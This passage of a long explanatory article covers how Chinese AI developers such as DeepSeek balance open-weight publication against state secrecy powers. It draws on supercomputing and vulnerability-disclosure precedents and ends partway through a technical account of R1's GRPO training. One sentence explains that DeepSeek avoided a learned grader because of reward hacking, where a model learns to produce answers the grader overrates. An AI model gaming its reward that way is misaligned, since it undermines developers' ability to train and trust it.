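# Chinese AI developers between open publication and state secrecy

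## What a lab can publish or withhold, and what the Chinese state can require

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numerical parameters that training produces. Chinese companies have released many of the strongest such models since January 2025, when the Hangzhou startup DeepSeek published its R1 model. But some of the people who build these models reportedly cannot travel abroad freely, and officials have reportedly discussed with several of the companies whether foreigners should have access to their best work.

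A company can be both open and secretive because publishing a model involves several decisions that it can make separately. Chinese law gives officials strong control over some of those decisions and almost none over others.

### The developers

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release capable models openly, but most of the argument over openness concerns six companies. The best known is DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng launched in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). Liang still controls it after two funding rounds in 2026 that brought in outside investors, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

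Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. In September 2025 these overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Moonshot AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and MiniMax are startups of the same generation. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai makes the GLM models. ByteDance, the large internet company that owns TikTok, has also published some of its models.

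### What a lab can disclose

Meinhardt and colleagues describe release as a gradient, from models that only the developer can use to models that anyone can download. This is a fair description of access to the model, but it leaves out much of what a lab knows. A company can let anyone download its model while disclosing almost nothing else.

Of everything a company can disclose about a model, the weights are the hardest to take back. Anyone who has them can run the model on private machines, without the developer's app or programming interface (API), and can retrain it for other purposes. The licence sets the legal terms. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 under terms that limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. A month later it released R1 under the MIT License, which permits nearly anything. Alibaba similarly loosened its terms between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3.

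A methods paper is for a different reader, the engineer who wants to know how the developer built the model. DeepSeek's *Transparency* page has technical reports and model cards (short fact sheets) for the models the company has released. In a December 2026 risk policy, DeepSeek committed to publishing a model card with every general-purpose model but a technical report only where appropriate, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The company did not disclose R1's training cost, $294,000 in computing, until it published a paper in *Nature* months after the model's release, according to the news site tech360.tv.

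An outsider who wants to rebuild a model needs its training code, and the code that runs the finished model is of little help. A listing that says only that code is available is therefore easy to misread. The AI Agent Index's entry *deepseek v3* marks the weights, code and documentation of DeepSeek-V3 as available and its data as closed, but it has a single line for all types of code. Meinhardt and colleagues write that developers seldom share training code and training data, though many people regard sharing them as the condition for calling a system "open source". Chinese officials and companies often use that phrase when only the weights are open.

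Labs disclose least about their training data. Researchers at Stanford and other universities grade AI companies on 100 disclosure items, 15 of which cover how a company acquires and processes its data. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek earned four of those 15 points. It had explained where its synthetic data (text that other models generate) came from and what it was for, and had described in general terms how and why it cleans data. It had not named its web crawler, its main public datasets, its licensed sources or the people who write and label data for it. DeepSeek said it trained V3's base model on "plain web pages and e-books", but the graders gave no credit for this statement because it left unclear whether the company had crawled the pages itself or taken them from existing collections.

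Test results are more plentiful but harder to trust. Developers mostly report their own scores, and Meinhardt and colleagues cite a finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government test centre, that many leading models perform differently when someone other than the developer runs the test. Scores are also inflated when the test questions appear in a model's training data. None of the 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Open weights partly address these problems because outsiders can run their own new tests without permission.

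Finally, a lab can disclose or withhold the existence of models it has trained but not released. No public list of these models exists for any of the six companies. Officials evidently consider them worth discussing, since the talks on foreign access that Reuters reported in July 2026 also covered models "yet to be released", according to the summary in China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026).

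Companies that release their models' weights may disclose little else. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, three of the most influential publishers of weights, an average of 30 points out of 100 for transparency. IBM and AI21 Labs, whose flagship models are also open, averaged 81. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which keep the weights of their flagship models private, averaged about 40 on the same figures. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among six companies for which the researchers had to collect the information themselves, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Part of the reason for the average of 30 is therefore unwillingness to prepare a report. But the companies could have published the requested facts about data and computing anywhere, and had not.

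### Closure and concealment

Closure means keeping a model's weights or methods private while its existence and abilities are known. Concealment means keeping outsiders from learning that a capability exists or how strong it is. A model that a company offers only through an API is closed but not concealed. Customers cannot inspect it, retrain it or keep a copy, but anyone with an account can test it and compare its answers with those of rival models.

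Withholding a model's weights is easier to detect than concealing the model itself. If DeepSeek stopped posting weights but kept selling API access, developers around the world would notice at once, and they could still measure how good the new model was. If a lab trained a much stronger model and told nobody, the public record would look the same as if the model didn't exist. How often a lab releases models is therefore poor evidence of whether it is concealing one, since it can publish its second-best model and keep the best.

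Under its risk policy of December 2026, DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from hosted access (use through its website or API), according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). A model that failed the assessment for download could still be offered as a hosted service, which would be closure. If DeepSeek found the remaining risk unacceptable in both channels, it would release nothing. It promises model cards for the models it releases, so outsiders might have nothing to read about a withheld one. Whether this amounted to concealment would depend on whether DeepSeek announced the decision.

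The policy document was gone from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, a day after it appeared, and 观察者网 worked from copies that users had saved. Users can also keep copies of model weights after a lab withdraws them, with larger consequences.

### The state secrets law

The strictest instrument available to the Chinese state is the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress revised in February 2024 with effect from 1 May. Article 2 defines a state secret as a matter that has a vital bearing on national security and interests, has been identified as secret through a legal procedure, and may be known only to a limited number of people for a given period. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that this definition carries over from the earlier version. Article 13 lists the fields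 from which secrets can come, including science and technology and economic and social development. The list ends with any other matter that the national secrecy administration designates, which leaves officials a good deal of discretion.

The classification procedure narrows this somewhat. Articles 16 and 17 of the revised law, reproduced in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), specify who may classify information. Central and provincial state organs, and bodies they authorise, can classify at all three levels of secrecy. Organs of larger cities, and bodies they authorise, can use only the two lower levels. The head of each body, or someone the head designates, is responsible for classification. A body that believes a matter is above its authority must first protect it, then immediately refer it upwards. The national or provincial secrecy administration resolves disputes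 over whether something is secret, and also rules on this when investigators pursue a suspected leak.

A private company's model does not become a state secret just because it is powerful. Someone with authority has to classify it, and a company cannot do so without authorisation. But a lab that takes on secret work for a ministry or the armed forces must sign a confidentiality agreement, and for some kinds of work, including weapons research, it must first obtain a secrecy qualification. Material that the lab derives from an existing secret is classified at the same level as the original. Officials could also add a type of AI research to the detailed schedules that define what counts as secret in each field. Article 15 requires those schedules to be published only "within the relevant scope", so an outsider may be unable to tell whether this has happened. Implementing rules in force since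 September 2024 also require bodies with classifying power to list their secret matters, as China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024) explains.

The law applies to people as well as documents. Staff in posts that involve secrets need official approval to leave the country, and after they quit, a cooling-off period limits their new jobs and foreign travel. These rules would be a clear legal basis for travel controls on AI researchers, but only on those who hold such posts. Reports that some companies have collected employees' passports do not establish that those employees hold them.

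Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* says the revision mainly affects government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. This seems right for the ordinary business of an AI company that trains on web text and sells to the public. It is less reassuring about the future, because officials can change the schedules without changing the law.

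Article 64 of the revised law adds a looser category, "work secrets". These are matters that a public body, or another organisation handling state secrets, produces or obtains in its work, and that are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if disclosed. The 2023 draft had tied the category to obstruction of the body's work or to harm to national security or the public interest; the final text dropped those conditions and left the details to separate rules. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* criticises the term for lacking a clear definition. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the revision does not raise the stakes for people doing business in China. Because Article 64 applies only to public bodies and organisations that handle state secrets, it appears to do more to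 hide official pressure on AI companies than to hide their technology. A regulator's notes of a meeting with an AI company could be a work secret, while a model that a company with no secret work has built for itself would seem to fall outside the category.

### Data, registration and export rules

The Data Security Law of 2021 places the strictest controls on core data, meaning data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important matters of public livelihood or major public interests. Important data form the tier below, and regional and sectoral authorities draw up catalogues of what belongs there. A company that wants to send important data abroad must first pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since March 2024, a company need not treat data as important for this purpose unless an authority has notified it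 that the data are important or has publicly designated them as such.

An AI developer is most obviously exposed through its training data, which may include detailed maps, health records or government files. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that the law applies to AI systems wherever important data are involved. The law might also apply to model weights, since it defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, and a file of weights would seem to qualify. But an authority would still have to designate the weights, and a model trained on public web pages is not an obvious candidate. The law does not stop a company from describing its methods in a paper, provided the paper contains no protected data.

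China's 2023 interim measures require companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China to use lawful training data and screen what their systems produce. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also register the service with the regulator before launch and, in some cases, pass a security assessment, so the regulator can delay a chatbot's release in China. In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration began a national enforcement campaign whose targets included companies that had failed to register.

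The measures exclude research and development that the public cannot use, so a lab can train a model and keep it for internal work without registering it. As a result, the filing system gives outsiders no count of hidden models, and the regulator cannot rely on it for one either. Ethics rules in force since March 2026 partly fill this gap because they cover a wider range of AI activities, but most of the review is done by a committee that the company sets up.

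The commerce ministry can forbid or license a private company's transfer of technology listed in the export catalogue to foreigners, but it cannot use the catalogue to make the company withhold a model from customers in China. Officials proposed extending the catalogue to more AI technologies in October 2026.

### Guidance that nobody publishes

Officials can also simply talk to a company. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) carried the July report of meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, where participants discussed new export limits and tougher penalties for the theft of AI technology. Its sources were three people who spoke to Reuters anonymously because they were not authorized to talk to the media. The report is good evidence that the meetings took place, but much weaker evidence of what, if anything, officials asked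 the companies to do.

Informal guidance has the widest reach of these means. Officials can use it to influence weights, papers, hiring, travel or the timing of a launch without showing that a statute covers the case. But a request without a published text carries no stated penalty and may leave a company unsure what it has agreed to. Neither informal guidance nor any of the laws can recall a file that people abroad have already copied. When a company delays a model after a private meeting, outsiders have difficulty telling whether the state directed the delay or whether it came from cost, safety or commercial strategy, and the company may have reasons not to say.

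Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government certainly can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". Webster concludes that officials did not regard the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, because all three came out. The inference is sound for those models, at least if officials knew roughly what the companies were about to publish. It does not extend to Chinese models in general, because there would be no public record of a release that an official had talked a company out of.

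## Two earlier Chinese fields where publication was cut back

Chinese organisations once competed openly for international recognition in supercomputing and software security, but later stopped making much of their work in both fields public. Supercomputing centres appear to have feared that showing their strength would bring American sanctions. In software security, the state wanted to receive the information first.

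### Supercomputers

The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November. It relies on operators to run a standard calculation called Linpack and submit their machine's speed in calculations per second, or flops. A petaflop is a million billion flops, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.

China first took the top place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in 2010 with Tianhe-1A (Asian Scientist, *The Race To Exascale*, 2019). In 2015, the US government banned sales of high-end American chips for Chinese supercomputers. A year later, Sunway TaihuLight, which runs only on Chinese processors, took first place at 93 petaflops, and China overtook the United States in the number of listed systems (Feldman, *China Races Ahead in TOP500 Supercomputer List, Ending US Supremacy*, 2016). By November 2019, the list included 227 Chinese systems and 118 American ones (TOP500,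 2019), although the American machines were larger on average and had more total computing power.

China had already begun to hold back its best machines. In June 2019, South China Morning Post's *China ‘has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry’* cited anonymous sources who said that decision makers had kept the newest Shuguang computers off the Top500 list to avoid worsening the trade dispute with the United States. These machines could exceed 200 petaflops, while the American leader, Summit, had scored 148.6. Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* cites a later report by the trade publication HPCwire that two systems, at about 260 and 315 petaflops, were provisionally entered in 2019 and withdrawn before the list was published.

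If the aim was to avoid sanctions, it failed. Days after the June 2019 list came out, the US Commerce Department added five Chinese supercomputer developers to its Entity List, which effectively bars them from buying American technology. The department said one of them, Sugon, had acknowledged that the Chinese military was a customer, according to MIT Technology Review's *Supercomputing's just become the latest front in the US-China trade war*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added seven more organisations that April, including the national supercomputing centres in Wuxi and Shenzhen. The bureau accused them of supporting China's military, military modernisation or weapons programmes.

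By then China had two machines that could apparently have led the ranking. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported that both had passed one exaflop on Linpack in March 2021, when the fastest listed computer, Japan's Fugaku, stood at 442 petaflops. At a conference that November, David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, put Sunway OceanLight at 1.05 exaflops sustained, out of a theoretical peak of 1.3, and Tianhe-3 at 1.3 out of 1.7. China submitted neither machine to the list, and in 2022 the American machine Frontier became the first on it to pass one exaflop.

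Foreign specialists learned of the machines partly from Chinese contacts. The Next Platform first heard of the results from someone at a Chinese facility who was unhappy that so much engineering work would go unrecognised. The firmest evidence came from scientific papers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used the new Sunway machine to simulate a quantum computer, and their paper, *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*, described the hardware in detail. Their largest run used 107,520 processors with 390 cores each, or nearly 42 million cores. The paper gave the peak speed of one third of a processor as 4.7 trillion flops, which implies a theoretical peak of about 1.5 exaflops for all the processors in that run, close to Kahaner's estimate.

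The paper could not replace a Linpack score. The simulation ran at 1.2 exaflops in single precision, which uses shorter numbers than Linpack does. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who introduced Linpack and co-founded the ranking, said in 2022 that the performance of OceanLight and Tianhe-3 "remains a mystery", as the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* reported. A year later, after a workshop in Beijing, Dongarra told Ling, in *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, that three exascale machines might be running in China and that their operators had not run the benchmarks. The last point contradicts the 2021 reports. The concealment was therefore partial, because the machines' existence is well established but the only evidence of their exact speeds is what unnamed people told a few foreigners.

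Fear of sanctions is the best-supported explanation. A Chinese scientist involved with the ranking said in 2022 that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. Dongarra speculated that if China had the world's fastest computer, Washington might restrict technology further. *Supercomputing becoming a 'covert war?'* (2024), an editorial in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, argued more angrily that companies that did well on the list risked being blacklisted. The newspaper has an obvious interest in blaming the United States, but its account fits what the scientist and Dongarra said.

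The researchers may have had little choice. Chinese colleagues told Dongarra they were not permitted to submit, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. Even a domestic Chinese ranking left out the exascale machines, as Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers* noted.

The Next Platform's sources suspected another motive, that China did not want to take first place only to lose it to Frontier within months. The publication also pointed out that the benchmark runs came a month before the April 2021 sanctions and that the decision to stay quiet came early. So those sanctions probably did not cause the silence, though the 2015 chip ban and the 2019 listings could have.

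Smaller Chinese machines disappeared from the list more slowly. Hsiao's *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions* counts 173 Chinese systems in mid-2022, 134 in June 2023 and 62 by November 2024. This gradual decline probably explains why Tom's Hardware dates the end of submissions to about 2021 and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) dates it to 2023.

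### A partial return to the ranking

China resumed submissions to the TOP500 supercomputer ranking in June 2026, and LineShine, at the national centre in Shenzhen, took first place. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it reached 2.198 exaflops, against 1.809 for the American machine El Capitan. LineShine kept first place in November.

China's return to the list has been limited. TOP500 (2026) noted in November that no other big Chinese system had been reported. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are absent, though their estimated speeds would place both in the top five. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) describes one other new Chinese entry, a cloud system from China Telecom with Chinese processors and accelerators. China had 18 systems on the November list and the United States 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer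 LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

Even LineShine has been only partly disclosed. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) details its memory, network and power consumption but notes that the exact processor model, manufacturer and fabrication process are not stated. An American official trying to tighten export controls would want those facts most.

LineShine's host and builder had little left to lose by submitting it to the TOP500, because the 2021 Entity List rule already covered the Shenzhen centre and listed the builder's name, "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center", as one of the centre's aliases. A machine with Chinese-designed chips also suits an official message of self-reliance. People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) presents the result as a triumph over "severe technological blockades".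 Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that China hoped to convince the world that export controls are useless. But the existing sanctions cannot be the whole explanation, since the United States had also blacklisted OceanLight's host and Tianhe-3's chip designer by April 2021, and those machines stayed off the TOP500. One possible difference is that in 2021 China still depended on foreign factories to make advanced chips, and further sanctions could have cut off its access to them.

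Most large American cloud companies also don't enter their AI computers in the ranking, and Goodrich said that LineShine would not make the top five if they did. LineShine came only fourth on the benchmark that most resembles AI work.

### Software flaws

A newly discovered software flaw is useful to an attacker until the software's maker repairs it, so it matters who learns of it first. Researchers from Chinese companies, notably Qihoo 360 and Tencent, used to win prizes at Pwn2Own, a contest in Canada whose organisers pass the winning discoveries to the software's makers for repair. In 2017 Qihoo 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, publicly criticised taking such discoveries abroad. Chinese teams were absent from the March 2018 contest, which the organisers attributed to regulatory changes in some countries.

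A Chinese contest, the Tianfu Cup, began in Chengdu that November. Patrick Howell O'Neill reported in 2021 that American officials had linked a prize-winning iPhone attack from the first contest to surveillance of Uyghurs that took place before Apple fixed the flaw. If the officials were right, moving the contest to China gave people working for the state a chance to use a discovery that Pwn2Own would have sent directly to Apple.

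China turned this preference into a general rule in 2021. Regulations in force since 1 September 2021 require companies that provide network products in China to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The regulations also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. They encourage researchers who find flaws in other people's products to tell the ministry, but the 48-hour duty does not apply to those researchers.

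Alibaba Cloud soon discovered that officials expected more than the text required. On 24 November 2021, one of its engineers reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in many programs, to the Apache Software Foundation, the American organisation that maintains it. The ministry said it learned of the problem from others on 9 December. Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats. The company said it had not at first recognised how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its reporting.

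The penalty was mild, and its legal basis is unclear. The rule allowed Alibaba Cloud to inform Apache, as the software's maker, and the 48-hour reporting duty applied most clearly to flaws in a company's own products. Other Chinese companies could still see that it was risky to tell a foreign maker about a flaw without promptly telling the ministry.

In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency response centre. That centre's partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a security company that has worked with the military. Intelligence officers could therefore receive details of a flaw before it is repaired, though the study does not establish how often they have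 used such flaws.

Microsoft went further in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, observing that China-based groups had used more previously unknown flaws over the past year and judging that this probably reflected the new rule. The timing fits, but the groups could also have found or bought more flaws themselves. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated Log4j in 2022, was more cautious, warning that the rule could give the Chinese government time to exploit flaws before anyone repaired them.

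The rule gives officials early access to flaws without requiring permanent secrecy. Makers can still repair a flaw, and researchers can still publish it afterwards. A government could similarly demand that AI developers let it examine each model before release, without ending open publication.

### Why AI models are a different case

The Chinese state lost fairly little by keeping work secret in both fields. An unlisted supercomputer runs the same simulations as a listed one, and the main loss is recognition for its engineers. A security flaw becomes less useful to an intelligence service as more people learn of it, because someone will fix it.

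AI developers benefit when their models are widely used. Outside programmers who adopt an open-weight model write tools for it, adapt it to new tasks and find its faults, and some of them become paying customers for the developer's hosted access. Qwen could not have spread as it did if Alibaba had kept the weights private. A ban on open-weight releases would therefore deprive Chinese companies of something commercially valuable and leave foreign programmers to build on models from elsewhere. Unlike a national supercomputing centre, most of the affected companies are private and need customers or investors.

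This difference does more to protect the publication of good models than of a company's best model, which the company can still keep for internal work. Outsiders might also find a model kept this way harder to detect than OceanLight, which they could study because scientists had used it for research and wanted credit for the results.

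## What DeepSeek published with R1 in January 2025, and why

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese labs hurried to build their own models. Many started from Meta's open-weight Llama models, as Meinhardt and colleagues recount. They therefore knew how useful open weights were to a user before they had much of their own to publish.

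In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 暗涌Waves, available in English as ChinaTalk's *The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng explained why he thought Llama was the wrong starting point for a lab like his. Copying Llama's design made sense for a company that wanted to launch an app quickly, he said, but DeepSeek was aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the international leaders: twice as much because their model designs and training were less efficient, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. With that handicap and no legal way to buy the best chips, DeepSeek had an obvious reason to study efficiency.

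DeepSeek published this research as it went along. According to *The DeepSeek Series*, a technical overview, four of the company's papers, from DeepSeek-LLM to R1, share the aim of building ever larger models with as little money, memory and instability as possible. In May 2024, DeepSeek introduced V2, which used a new form of attention (the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it) that needed only 5 to 13% of the usual memory. Running V2 cost about one yuan per million tokens (words and word fragments), roughly a seventieth of the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba and other large Chinese companies soon cut their prices in response.

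### Liang's reasons for publishing

Liang could decide alone whether to publish, because his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for all of DeepSeek's work in 2024 and he had no outside investors to persuade. In an earlier interview, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he explained that he had set DeepSeek up as a separate company because its models had no direct connection with finance. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that government support has contributed substantially to the growth of Chinese open-weight models generally, but nothing in the 2024 interview suggests that officials asked DeepSeek to release its models openly.

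The interviewer asked how a company can protect itself if it gives its inventions away. Liang answered that secrecy brings only a temporary lead in a fast-moving technology, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that keeps learning. "Open source, publishing papers, in fact, do not cost us anything," he said.

This is hard to reconcile with a remark he made later in the same interview, that technology has no secrets but copying it takes time and money. If copying takes time, a detailed paper shortens it, and the company that publishes gives up part of its lead. Liang presumably expected DeepSeek to have moved on by the time others caught up. An imitator also could not have taken much from DeepSeek in 2024, because the company earned a small margin on its API, had no plans to raise money and did not regard selling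 cloud services as its main business.

Liang also called open source more of a cultural act than a commercial one, and said that it earns respect. He thought Chinese companies had lived off other people's inventions for thirty years and should start to contribute. His more practical argument was that Nvidia's lead depends on a Western community of engineers who can see the next generation of technology coming, while many Chinese chip projects struggle because they have no such community and get their information second-hand. This is a good reason to share research with Chinese chipmakers and software companies, but a weaker one for sharing it with the rest of the world.

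Recruitment was probably one reason DeepSeek published, but the evidence is thin. The company hired mostly new graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university, and Liang said that nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad. Young researchers have reputations to make, and he observed that they take satisfaction in seeing others follow their inventions. But when the interviewer asked how a company that avoids publicity could attract the best people, Liang answered that it works on the hardest problems, and he did not mention openness.

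There is a stronger case that DeepSeek published to gain credibility. American engineers and analysts praised the V2 paper, and Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, applied its training set-up to his own models. Few people abroad would have believed an obscure hedge-fund offshoot if it had claimed, without giving details, to have trained a leading model with limited chips. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* called how much DeepSeek shared about V3 the striking part of that release. Outsiders later used those details to check the company's most disputed number.

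Adoption brought in money only indirectly, because a company that runs R1 on its own machines owes DeepSeek nothing. Liang discussed the business with investors on 20 May 2026, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*, and minutes of the meeting leaked in July. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports from the minutes that he told them business customers were the largest source of revenue. After R1 came out, many Chinese companies and government bodies connected DeepSeek's models to their internal systems. ChinaTalk judges that much of this was a fad, but that some customers stayed and must be paying for API use. Liang apparently gave investors a hypothetical figure of hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue from businesses for 2026. If the minutes are accurate, free weights worked as advertising, though Liang could not have known this when he chose to publish.

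A shortage of computing power could be another motive. When other people run a model on their own machines, its developer gains users it lacks the chips to serve. Liang complained in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the chip bans, not money, but he did not give this as a reason for openness. The shortage cannot explain why DeepSeek began publishing weights, because it did so before it had many users to turn away, but it may help explain why DeepSeek continued once it had become popular. In February 2025 DeepSeek calculated that an average day's traffic was worth $562,027 at R1's API prices, more than six times what the traffic cost to serve. The figure was theoretical because it counted free use as if customers had paid. Still, with margins that large, a company with plenty of spare chips would have had good reason to keep every user for itself.

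The interviewer noted that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had moved from open to closed models, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. "We will not change to closed source," Liang replied, and said a strong technical ecosystem mattered more. Six months later, DeepSeek had to decide whether to keep this promise with R1.

### The base model

DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3-Base, the raw version of the model it had released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives its size as 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. V3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which contains many small networks called experts. For each token, it scores the experts and uses only the highest-scoring ones, plus one shared expert that processes every token. Processing a token therefore takes about as much computation as it would in a model one-eighteenth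 of V3's size.

Such models can overload some chips and leave others idle if the scoring keeps choosing the same experts. Earlier designers discouraged this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small number to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowered this number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The number affects only which experts the model selects, not how much weight it gives to their output.

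DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but slower connections between chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*. The engineers worked around this by writing software that sends data between chips while they are still calculating. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less time and memory than longer ones.

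The V3 report also revealed that DeepSeek had used a model from the R1 series to teach V3's chat version to reason. The lab was therefore already using, internally, a reasoning model whose weights it had not published. It did not hide the model's existence, since the report named the series and DeepSeek had offered the public a preview, R1-Lite-Preview, in November 2024.

### Rewards for answers that a program can check

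In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that DeepSeek trained this way. The scores for the first, R1-Zero, came from fixed rules. The model had to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. R1-Zero also earned a reward for writing its working between two markers before it answered.

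DeepSeek showed R1-Zero no worked solutions at this stage. It also chose not to use a second neural network to grade the answers, because a model in training can learn to produce answers that such a grader overrates, a problem called reward hacking. But fixed rules work only where a program can recognise a right answer, which DeepSeek later gave as its reason for leaving mathematical proofs out of the training questions.

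The algorithm that turns scores into changes in the model is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual alternative, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model, typically as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the average score of the group serves as the expectation. If G answers earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is:

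A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. Training then makes the first answer more probable and the other three less so.

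If two of the four answers were right, the advantages would be only 1 and −1, so the algorithm reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four were right or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on a base model that can already solve some hard problems some of the time.

DeepSeek also limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. Let ρ_i be the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. For each answer, training tries to increase:

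min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D

The "clip" function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, raising a right answer's probability by more than 20% in one update would bring no further benefit. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO keeps two copies of the model in memory while the older method needs three, but that its advantage formula is biased in some ways. One bias appears in the example above, where dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

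### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's performance on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Over thousands of training steps, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%. An early version of OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model of the time, scored 74.4% and 83.3% on the same two measures. R1-Zero was well behind it in competitive programming, with a rating of 1,444 against 1,843.

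During training, R1-Zero's written reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model began to revisit earlier steps and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not directly rewarded either behavior.

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the 2024 contest took place before July 2024, when V3's training data end, so V3-Base may have been trained on some of its problems. DeepSeek later said that it removed text that matched test questions and took its mathematics training problems only from contests before 2023. It conceded that its filter would miss paraphrased questions. But such exposure can hardly account for most of the improvement, because V3-Base was trained on the same text and scored only 15.6%.

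R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. Its working was hard to read and often mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore started again from V3-Base and built R1 in four stages:

1. It trained the base model on a few thousand long, readable solutions, some of which people had edited from R1-Zero's output.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping the working in one language. This slightly lowered performance.
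3. It collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other tasks, and trained V3-Base afresh on all of them.
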